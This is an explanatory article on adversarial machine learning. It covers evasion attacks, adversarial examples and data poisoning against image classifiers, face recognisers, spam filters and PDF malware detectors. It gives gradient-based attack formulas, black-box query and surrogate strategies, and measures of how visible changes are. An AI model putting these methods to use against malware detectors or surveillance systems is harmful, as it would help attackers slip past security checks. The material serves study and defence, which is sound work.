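# Evasion Attacks, Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning: Visible and Imperceptible Changes to a Model's Input

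## When a modified input acts and who can see it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Many of these attacks alter an image so that a model misreads it. An evasion attack alters an image before a trained model reads it, causing an error on that image. Data poisoning alters training images, so that the model trained on them makes errors later. Either kind of alteration may be obvious or too faint for people to detect. The timing of an attack is independent of its visibility, though writers often associate faint changes with one kind of attack and visible changes with the other.

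### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, here an image, and returns one label, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "airliner", from a fixed list. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a probability for each label. The network's behavior depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. There may be many millions of them, and a training procedure sets them using labelled examples.

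The procedure uses the loss to measure how wrong the model is. A common version is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gave the correct label a probability of 90 per cent has a loss of about 0.11 on that image, and one that gave it 10 per cent has a loss of about 2.3. Lecture notes from MIT describe training as finding the weights θ that make loss(θ, x, y) as small as possible, where x is an image and y is its correct label.

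The procedure computes a gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the examples until the loss stops falling. NIST (2025), the United States government's standards institute, calls this the training stage in its taxonomy of attacks. In the deployment stage that follows, the model labels new images, ordinarily with its weights fixed.

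The same calculation works on the image. Hold the weights still, ask how the loss would change if each pixel value rose a little, and the gradient has one number per pixel value. Somebody who wants an error can then push every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did so in a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

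Here J is the loss, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The budget ε is the most any pixel value may change, and η is the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, this perturbation changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph.

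Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple model to explain how tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, and every pixel value moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n. For an image with 150,000 pixel values and an average weight size of 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 raises the total by 10.5. No single pixel changes noticeably, but the changes all shift the total in the same direction, whereas the effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out.

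A poisoner acts less directly, before the model's weights exist or before they are updated, and influences them by choosing training data.

### How a face recogniser puts a name to a face

Much of the practical interest in altered photos concerns face recognition. Unlike a plain classifier, a face recogniser can identify people who were not in its network's training data.

*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, describes how recognition works. A detector first finds the face in a photo, and the system crops the photo and brings the face into a standard position. A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Developers train the network to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. This also works for people who were not in the training photos,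 so the operator needs only a reference set of labelled photos of the people it wants to recognise, with the embedding of each. To identify the person in a new, unlabelled photo (the probe), the system computes the photo's embedding and looks for the nearest one in the reference set.

Some face in the reference set will always be nearest to the probe, so the system also applies a distance threshold. If f is the network, p the probe and r the closest reference photo, the system reports the name attached to r only when the distance between f(p) and f(r) is below a chosen limit τ. Otherwise it reports no match. Some systems measure similarity instead of distance, and they report a name only when the score exceeds the limit.

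These steps discard much of the input. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) follows one surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values through a current system. The detector marks five landmarks on the face, alignment leaves a crop of 12,544 pixels, the network reduces the crop to an embedding of 512 numbers, and the comparison yields a single similarity score. To defeat the match, an attacker only has to disrupt that score, and can do so at any earlier step, for instance by keeping the detector from finding a face. According to *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022), commercial systems often add a test for printed photos, replayed videos and masks before the embedding step.

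Face recognition involves three collections of photos. Training photos shape the network, reference photos link faces to identities, and probes are the faces the system has to identify. One person's pictures are a tiny share of the training photos, because developers train a good network on millions of faces, and many operators buy or license a trained network. In the reference set, the same few pictures can be the only information the system has about that person. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) states that the system cannot identify somebody without at least one labelled photo of them in the set.

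Photos also move between the collections. Wenger and colleagues report that US border authorities add pictures of foreign travellers, taken at entry points, to a larger government database as reference images. The same altered picture could therefore act first as a probe and later as reference data, without further changes.

### Two questions, four combinations

Altered images differ in when the change acts and whether people notice it, which gives four combinations.

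| When the change acts | People do not notice it | People can see it |
|---|---|---|
| On an input to a finished model (evasion) | Faint noise on a test image | Patterned glasses in front of a face recogniser |
| On the data a model learns from (poisoning) | Faint noise on training photos | A white square on training photos |

Researchers have produced examples for every cell. The top left includes the noise used by Goodfellow and colleagues and a picture of a pig in the MIT notes that a classifier labelled an airliner. For the top right, NIST cites printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or identify them as somebody else. The frames are plainly visible, and people wore them only after the systems had finished training.

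The bottom-left cell holds the "unlearnable" photos that Wenger and colleagues describe. Added noise makes the training procedure treat these photos as already learnt, so it makes few useful adjustments to the weights. The last cell holds an example from NIST's glossary, in which an attacker poisons a model so that a square of white pixels makes it return a label the attacker chose. The square has to appear on some of the training photos and again on the image that the attacker later wants misread. This still counts as poisoning, since the later square works only because of what the model learnt from the earlier ones.

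In looser everyday usage, people tend to call invisible noise an "adversarial example", a visible disguise "evasion", and the invisible cloaks that some people add to photos before posting them "poisoning". Specialists can also link adversarial examples to invisibility. NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misbehave and doesn't mention visibility, but the main text adds that such inputs often remain imperceptible to humans. The "often" is correct, but it is easily dropped when people repeat the claim. Kotyan (2023), in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, avoids this confusion by classifying attacks from eleven perspectives, with perceivable versus non-perceivable as one perspective and poisoning versus evasion as part of another.

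People probably associate poisoning with invisible digital changes and evasion with visible physical ones because of the best-known cases. All six tools that Wenger and colleagues list as targeting the network's training or the reference set work on digital files, where small changes to pixels are the natural method, while the memorable pictures of evasion show people in odd glasses. But of the fifteen tools on the same list that act at the moment of matching, nine are purely digital, five are purely physical, and one works both ways. Digital changes can also be visible, as when one of the nine digital tools paints make-up around the eyes. None of these associations is true by definition, so an argument that relies on one ("it's poisoning, so nobody will see it") is incomplete.

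Face recognition does not quite fit the rows of the table. When an altered photo enters a reference set, the embedding network has already been trained, but the system as a whole now stores an inaccurate representation of someone's face. Wenger and colleagues class this as poisoning.

### Protectors and operators

The word "attack" suggests malice, often accurately, as when someone alters a stop sign so that a car misreads it. But a person who uses a privacy tool to alter a portrait before posting it, so that a face search company cannot index it, is using an attacker's methods for self-defence. Wenger and colleagues say this person "takes the role of an attacker", and *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) urges researchers to talk with protesters and others who attack systems for socially beneficial reasons.

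Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such protective uses, turn the vocabulary around as well. They call the owner of the image the protector and the party running the unwanted system the adversary. "Protector" is a good word for the person who alters an image to keep a model from using it. For the other side "operator" is safer than "adversary", since it names the party that trains or runs the model without deciding who is in the wrong. (A fugitive can be a protector in this sense, and a hospital can be an operator.)

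A robust model, which the security literature treats as an achievement, is an obstacle for someone who modifies an image to protect it. The order of moves also changes, with the model's operator acting last. Zhang and colleagues point out that the protector controls the image only until release. After that, the operator can compress it, restore it or process it specifically to strip out the protection, and the protector cannot change the copies already taken.

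### What the protector can know about the model

The gradient method needs the model's weights. In what security researchers call white-box access, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can at most submit images and see the answers. NIST also lists grey-box cases in between, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights.

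An attacker with only black-box access can still proceed in two ways. One is to send the model many slightly different images and work out from its answers which changes help. According to NIST, recent techniques of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have access to, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Poisoners use surrogates in the same way.

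Goodfellow and colleagues report that an adversarial example often transfers, fooling models of different designs trained on different data. But the attack becomes less effective. In their experiments with handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the examples computed on a model of its own kind, but only 40.9 per cent of those computed on a second network. The second network was larger and had been trained on adversarial examples, so the difference may not be due to transfer alone, but a drop of more than half is still reason to be cautious about relying on a surrogate.

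Someone posting a photo usually has to rely on a surrogate model because, in the typical case Zhang and colleagues describe, the user cannot even query the commercial recogniser that will index the picture. Black-box tests are therefore the most useful to a protector, since success against a model whose weights were open to inspection is weak evidence of success against a company's private one. Someone checking a model's security learns most from a white-box attack, which shows the worst that an informed attacker could do. Of the 30 proposals that Wenger and colleagues counted, seven assumed white-box access and only 12 had been tested against at least one real-world recogniser.

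## Evasion attacks and adversarial examples

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) defines evasion by the attack's timing and goal. The attacker acts at test time, cannot tamper with training data, and wants a detector to classify a malicious file as harmless. The definition does not depend on whether people can see the changes.

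### Spam that still had to sell

Earlier work on junk e-mail also did not require changes to be imperceptible. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spammers who added innocent words to their messages and broke up suspicious words with punctuation. Recipients could see the odd wording, but that didn't matter to the spammer as long as the message got through and still sold something.

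Dalvi and colleagues model this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter is naive Bayes, a simple classifier that gives each feature of a message (say, whether a certain word appears) a score, the logarithm of how much likelier that feature is in spam than in ordinary mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer knows the scores and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total down far enough:

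minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) subject to Σ [s(xᵢ) − s(xᵢ′)] ≥ gap(x)

Here Wᵢ is the cost of changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′, s is the score, and the gap is how far the message's score exceeds the threshold. Suppose an e-mail is 3 points over. Deleting the product's name might remove all 3 points at a cost of 10, while adding two harmless words might remove 1.5 points each at a total cost of 2, so the spammer adds the words. If even the cheapest solution costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer leaves the e-mail as it was. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer won't alter e-mails to the point "where they no longer help sell his product".

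In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows the filter completely. Their spammer instead sends test messages and watches which ones get through. Given one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, the spammer can turn the blocked message into the other by changing one feature at a time. At some point the filter's decision changes, and the last feature changed before that must have some weight in the filter. With n features, this takes at most n test messages.

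If the features are numerical and the filter adds them up with weights, further queries reveal roughly how large the other weights are relative to each other. The best attack then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek define cost as what the spammer loses by departing from the e-mail that would make the best sales pitch. For yes-or-no features, they prove that finding out whether a feature matters at all can be computationally intractable, but that the spammer can still find a message that passes the filter at no more than twice the lowest possible cost, provided every change costs the same.

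### A budget for the attacker

Biggio and colleagues extended this kind of attack to classifiers that do more than add up weighted features. Their detector computes a score g(x) for a file x and treats the file as legitimate if the score is below zero. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

x* = arg min g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The attacker searches all files within distance d_max of the original for the one with the lowest, and so most harmless, score g. The method is gradient descent, as in training, except that it changes the input while the weights stay fixed. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers g, returns to the edge of the permitted region if the step went outside it, and repeats. Any score below zero would count as a success, but Biggio and colleagues aim for the lowest score they can reach because a defender could catch a file just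 below zero by moving the threshold slightly.

The distance, they write, should reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of the changes. A spammer, for example, might be able to change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Their main experiment uses PDF files that carry malware and limits how many keywords the attacker can add. These keywords mark objects inside the file, such as scripts and page layouts. The attacker may only add objects, because adding one is easy but removing one is likely to corrupt the file. The changed file must still open and run its malicious code, but it doesn't have to look like the original.

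The experiments used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with each detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features as the spam filters do. The attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached a cap of 100, then moved on to the next. An attacker who had only 100 sample files, labelled them by querying the detector and trained a surrogate on them did nearly as well as one who knew the detector itself.

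Small neural networks resisted the plain attack better because their scores were almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues changed the search to favor files that resembled known harmless ones, the networks became much easier to evade.

They also applied the attack to a handwritten 3, aiming to make a classifier read it as a 7. Without the reward for resemblance, the altered digit fooled the classifier but looked little like a 7. With the reward, it looked like a mixture of 3 and 7. The change was visible in both cases, and a viewer might well be unsure how to label the mixture.

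### Where invisibility came in

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes this as the first demonstration that optimisation could find evasive inputs, ahead of the similar discovery for deep networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), instead treats the two as independent discoveries made in the same year. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the deep-network result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples".

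Szegedy and colleagues were studying image recognition, not fraud or malware. They wanted to know whether a network that labels photographs accurately still does so when the photographs are changed very slightly. To test this, they needed changes that could not alter the right answer. Changes too faint to see meet that requirement, because a picture of a car remains a picture of a car. If the network's label changes, the new label is a mistake. Similarly, an altered spam message is still spam as long as it sells, and altered malware is still malware as long as its code runs.

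Their optimisation turns Biggio's around. It fixes a wrong label ℓ and looks for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = ℓ and every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Solving this exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen label. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet labelled all the altered images in their main illustration "ostrich". The paper's abstract describes the changes as "hardly perceptible" and its introduction describes them as "imperceptible", but the evidence for both descriptions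 is a set of pictures, not a test on viewers.

In a comparison on handwritten digits, the less visible change reduced the target network's accuracy more. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable for people, but accuracy was 51 per cent.

Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on separate halves of the digit dataset. A network trained on one half misclassified 5.9 per cent of the adversarial examples built for a network trained on the other. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, it misclassified 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent of images with random noise of the same strength. An example that is adversarial for one model therefore may or may not be adversarial for another.

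### Why many small changes add up

Searching for the smallest perturbation is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the search with the single step described earlier, known as the fast gradient sign method, and justified it with their model of weighted pixel values. If pixel value i has weight wᵢ and changes by ηᵢ, the score shifts by wᵢηᵢ, and within the budget this is largest when ηᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). Over the whole image,

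largest possible change in the score = ε · Σ|wᵢ|

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.001 and ε is 8/255 (eight brightness steps), the score can move by (8/255) × 0.001 × 150,528, which is about 4.7.

In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, a drop of 4.7 takes a model from 90 per cent confidence in the right label to about 7 per cent. If every pixel value instead moved up or down by the same eight steps at random, and the weights were all of equal size, the score would typically move by only about 0.012. Choosing the signs makes the effect almost 400 times larger. (The true maximum is a little lower for real images, since a pixel that is already black or white can move only one way.)

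What an attack looks like depends on how its changes to the input are limited. With a limit on the total change, the PDF attack made the whole change to the keyword with the largest weight, which is conspicuous. With a limit on each value separately, the best attack on the same kind of model changes every value slightly, which is faint. Both attacks exploit a weighted sum.

A neural network has no single set of weights that applies directly to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treat the loss as roughly linear close to the image, with the gradient in place of w:

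J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σ ηᵢ · (∇ₓJ)ᵢ

The argument for the linear model then gives the gradient-sign formula. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the best-known picture made with it, a panda that the classifier labelled a gibbon.

For logistic regression, the step involves no approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent at an ε of 0.25. At an ε of 0.1, a neural network for small colour photographs misclassified 87.15 per cent of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change to the digits is visible. Their paper, one of the founding works on adversarial examples, still treats the correct labels as unchanged because people can read the altered digits easily.

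Researchers dispute whether linearity explains the weakness of neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare but densely scattered pockets among ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that once they had altered an image far enough in the right direction, the model kept mislabelling it over a wide range of further changes in that direction. They also tested a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only to inputs near familiar ones. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent.

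*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation by examining networks that apply a different linear formula in each region of their input space. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should fall in the same region. They fell in different regions, and the gradient-sign direction crossed significantly more region boundaries than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The criticism doesn't invalidate the attack, which only needs the loss to rise along the chosen direction, but the attack's derivation is only a rule of thumb for deep networks, although it is a proof for linear models.

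### Narrow and broad definitions

In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input deliberately made to cause an error. In the narrow sense, it must also look unchanged to people. Much of the literature on images still follows Szegedy and colleagues in using the narrow sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted perturbation to a real one, and stresses that the two can look identical to the human eye.

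In the glossary of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example in a way close to the broad sense, as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior of a machine learning model" "at deployment time". This definition doesn't require the sample to resemble its original, but elsewhere they say that adversarial examples "are similar to the original sample", for instance by some measure of distance. The glossary has no entry for evasion. In the main text, they describe the attacker's goal as generating adversarial examples, whose label the attacker can change at will, "often with only minimal perturbation".

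These wordings differ slightly, and the glossary's is more useful for work beyond photographs, because the requirements there often have little to do with visual similarity. Vassilev and colleagues themselves note that an altered text has to respect the meaning of the original, and that altered network traffic or program code has to satisfy technical constraints.

The narrow sense would also leave out much of what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images, without computing any gradients. These pages are adversarial examples in the broad sense, whether or not a visitor would have noticed the changes.

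### An object and an act

An adversarial example is an input, while evasion is the act of using an input to attack a trained model, so the two are not the same and neither is a type of the other.

Evasion attempts and adversarial examples can each occur without the other. If an attacker alters a file and submits it but the model doesn't misbehave, the attacker has attempted evasion without producing an adversarial example as the NIST glossary defines it. Developers also make adversarial examples to strengthen their own models, not to evade them. In adversarial training, they add these examples, with the correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to reduce the error rate on gradient-sign examples from the 89.4 per cent mentioned earlier to 17.9 per cent, and the error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly.

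In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues limit adversarial examples to "testing" samples, but they describe adversarial training as developers adding "adversarial examples" to training data. The term evidently refers to how someone made the input, even when the input is later used for something other than attacking a finished model.

### Four borderline cases

The definitions are easiest to tell apart on inputs that resemble the standard case in some respects only.

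| Case | Evasion attack | Adversarial example, broad sense | Adversarial example, narrow sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary photo that a model misreads | No | No | No |
| Meaningless static that a model labels with confidence | Yes, if someone made it for that purpose | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| A photo unlike anything in the training data | Only if someone altered it to cause the error | Only on the same condition | Only if the alteration is also invisible |
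| A faint perturbation on a training photo | No, it is poisoning | Depends on which error counts | Depends on which error counts |

The ordinary photo is the easiest case because nobody made it to cause an error. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude plain inaccuracy from the field. Somebody could collect such photos and submit one to cause an error, but by a strict definition this still isn't evasion, because the photo is unaltered. The term is also used more loosely. Vassilev and colleagues include among their real-world cases of evasion people who tried to get past the identity service ID.me with images or videos of somebody else. Those pictures may have been unaltered, and a face recogniser could have correctly identified the person they showed.

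Meaningless images, which are not altered versions of an original, can also fool classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues call these "rubbish class" examples and treat them as related to adversarial examples. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever it assigned any digit a probability above one half. It made this error on 98.35 per cent of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent. They also took a single gradient step from noise to produce images that a photo classifier would assign to a chosen category. This worked in about three quarters of attempts, averaged over ten categories.

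The broad sense covers such an image if somebody made it to fool the classifier. The narrow sense doesn't, because there is no original for it to look unchanged from. The NIST glossary's definition is also an awkward fit because it uses the word "modified". Errors are harder to define here too, because a classifier that must choose among ten digits has no correct label to give. It can only avoid a mistake by spreading its probability over all ten.

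Inputs outside the training distribution are common in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as data from a different time, and possibly from other conditions or another environment. If a model trained only on summer photographs misclassifies a street in snow, the error is neither evasion nor an adversarial example, because nobody intended to cause it.

Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs can still overlap, because the first category depends on why somebody made an input and the second on how typical it is. Biggio and colleagues found that their search could reach regions where real files hardly ever occur and the detector's score is unreliable. Partly for this reason, they rewarded resemblance to harmless files, which kept the attack among typical inputs. An attacker can thus produce an adversarial example outside the training distribution or well within it.

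A training photo with a faint perturbation looks like an adversarial example, but it is altered too early to count as evasion. The change affects a model that doesn't exist yet, and the errors it causes may occur on other photos. The NIST glossary's definition handles this case better than the broad or narrow one, because the terms "testing sample" and "deployment time" exclude it. The broad and narrow definitions don't specify which model has to err, or on which input.

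The same image can be an adversarial example for one model and poisoned data for another. Researchers have used adversarial examples as poisons, so a photo altered to fool one trained network can later enter another network's training data unchanged.

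## What it means for a change to be imperceptible

An adversarial example in the narrow sense has to look unchanged to people, but researchers support that claim in different ways. They may calculate that the perturbation is small by some formula, show the image to people who fail to detect a change, or find that people notice the change but don't mind it. None of these findings implies the others. The formula can be calculated without anyone looking at the image, and a person can see grain in a photo and still find it acceptable.

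Strictly speaking, a change is imperceptible only if people fail to detect it under stated viewing conditions. Researchers often use a distance formula instead, because an attack may compute the distance thousands of times while it searches for a perturbation, and nobody can test viewers at every step.

### Distances between pixel values

Write the original image as x and the altered one as x′, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let δ = x′ − x be the perturbation. Most papers measure δ with one of these distances:

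L0 = the number of pixels that differ

L2 = √(Σ δᵢ²)

L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. The budget ε in the gradient-sign method is a limit on L∞. (Some authors count colour values instead of pixels for L0.)

A 224-by-224 colour image has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values. The comparison below gives the size of three changes to such an image under each distance.

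| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves up or down by 8/255 | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.031 | Faint grain, or nothing |
| A 50 by 50 patch changes by 1.0 | 2,500 | 86.6 | 1 | An obvious square |
| One-pixel black and white stripes shift by one pixel | 50,176 | 388 | 1 | The same stripes |

The noise has an L2 of (8/255) × √150,528. The patch changes 7,500 values by 1 each, so its L2 is √7,500. Shifting the stripes turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which gives the largest possible L2 between two images of this size. The conspicuous patch is the smallest of the three changes under L0, because it covers only about 5 per cent of the pixels.

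The stripes are an artificial pattern, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about ordinary images. Shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large perturbation by any distance in this family.

An L2 figure also means little without the size of the image. An L2 of 6 spread evenly over the 224 by 224 image changes each value by about 4 of the 255 brightness steps, but over a 32 by 32 thumbnail it changes each value by about 28.

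L∞ became the usual choice because it helps researchers know the right label for an altered image without asking anyone, a reason that has little to do with eyesight. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that some distances are better than others for carrying the label over from the original image. He compares a handwritten 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2 but 0.996 apart in L∞. Moving every pixel of a 28 by 28 digit by 0.25 gives an L2 distance of 7, and people can still read the digit. An L2 budget that allowed this noise would also allow an attacker to turn that 7 into a 9, whereas an L∞ budget of 0.25 would not. Goodfellow adds that L0 can do better in other cases. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of L∞ "reasonable but arbitrary", since the number of changed pixels also matters to human observers.

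### Measures meant to follow human judgement

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of two images instead of single pixels. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks on computer vision, describes it as a comparison of luminance, contrast and structure on a scale from −1 to 1, with higher scores for more similar images. For a window x and its altered version y, the usual formula is

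SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is the variance of its brightness, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

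SSIM has an advantage over pixel distances because it reflects the fact that noise is visible on a blank wall but not among leaves. With C₂ at its usual 0.0009, random noise of 8/255 again gives a score of about 0.48 on a plain grey wall and about 0.99 on foliage whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2. The L∞ distance is the same in both cases.

The shifted stripes, however, score close to −1, the worst possible result, because white now sits where black was. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports similar failures in photographs. A slightly rotated and shifted picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against its original. A portrait with one actor's face swapped for another's scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the original portrait with some noise added.

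Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two images using a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, feed both images into a network already trained for another task, such as classification. At each position in several of its layers, the network produces a list of numbers. LPIPS scales each list to length one, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a learned weight, squares the results, and adds them up. It then averages these sums over all positions in each layer and adds the averages together. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means less similarity.

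The weights come from human judgements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 of them, most from viewers who saw a small image patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. People matched each other's choices 73.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. L2 matched people's choices 63.2 per cent of the time and SSIM 63.1 per cent. Networks trained for classification reached 67.0 to 68.9 per cent even before the weights were adjusted, which closes up to about half of the gap between L2 and a human judge.

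Those tests used blur, compression, noise and the output of image-processing software, not attacks on a network. A perturbation that shifts a network's activations could raise LPIPS without looking different to people. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already called adversarial examples "particularly disappointing" because researchers were using distances between network features to approximate perceived distance.

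The measures also give conflicting results in practice. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two attacks at the same budget. Both had an SSIM of around 0.96, which suggests they were equally faint, but one had an LPIPS of about 0.24 and the other about 0.38. Ordinary JPEG compression had low LPIPS scores despite leaving significant artefacts.

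### Close by the formula, different to the eye

Sharif and colleagues ask whether a small distance between two images is necessary or sufficient for them to look alike. It would be necessary if all pairs that look alike were a small distance apart, and sufficient if all pairs a small distance apart looked alike.

Two images can look alike even when the distance between them is large, as rotation and shifting show. In two 32 by 32 examples, a dog and a horse, rotating and shifting them changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each image, and the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43. Both animals still looked much the same, but a network now labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck.

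To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten labels for each image. One group saw the originals, another saw versions altered to fool only a network, and a third saw versions about as close to the originals but designed to fool people as well. They compared the groups' labels rather than asking people directly how similar two pictures were, because people can interpret that question in many ways.

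| Distance and size of change | Correct labels, originals | Correct labels, altered to fool a network | Correct labels, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4 to 5 per cent of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (32 by 32 photos) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (32 by 32 photos) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 images, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. A few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another, so people were confident in their wrong answers. For L2 and L∞, a program generated the images, increasing SSIM (structural similarity) for those meant to fool only the network and decreasing it for those meant to fool people too.

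These results show that the limits in the table don't guarantee similarity, but other limits might. An L∞ of 0.1 is more than 25 brightness steps, over three times the 8/255 in the earlier example. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might prevent this kind of abuse, though it might also be too low for an attack to succeed. They also warn against concluding that the changes in earlier papers' adversarial examples were visible, because an algorithm can produce faint changes even when its limit permits obvious ones.

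People's accuracy at labeling altered images is also an indirect measure of similarity, because someone can see a layer of grain on a picture and still label it "horse". High accuracy shows that people can still recognize the content, but it doesn't show that they can't detect the change.

### Asking people whether they see it

Several recent studies put the question of detection to viewers directly, but in ways that make their results hard to compare.

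*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes noise that keeps image generators from learning a person's face from a few photos. Volunteers looked at pairs of original and protected portraits, 30 pairs for each noise budget, and tried to identify the protected one. They did no better than chance at a budget of 4/255, but were right 60.8 per cent of the time at 8/255. This is a demanding test because people who see a portrait online don't usually have the original to compare it with.

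*IAP* (2025), which confines its changes to a patch of the image, also used pairs, but viewers could answer that both images looked clean or that both looked altered. The 28 viewers, all with a background in machine learning, picked out the new method's altered image 4.2 per cent of the time, against 94.5 per cent for another method. The 4.2 per cent is not comparable with the 60.8 per cent in the portrait study, because a viewer with only a faint suspicion can answer "both clean" when that option is available. A viewer who is forced to choose will guess from that suspicion and be right slightly more often than chance.

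Viewers can also judge images one at a time, which is closer to everyday use. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order. They flagged 42 per cent of the altered images at a budget of 16 brightness steps and 27.4 per cent at 8. Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how often participants flagged clean images, because a viewer who flagged 42 per cent of all images at random would catch 42 per cent of the altered ones without noticing any change.

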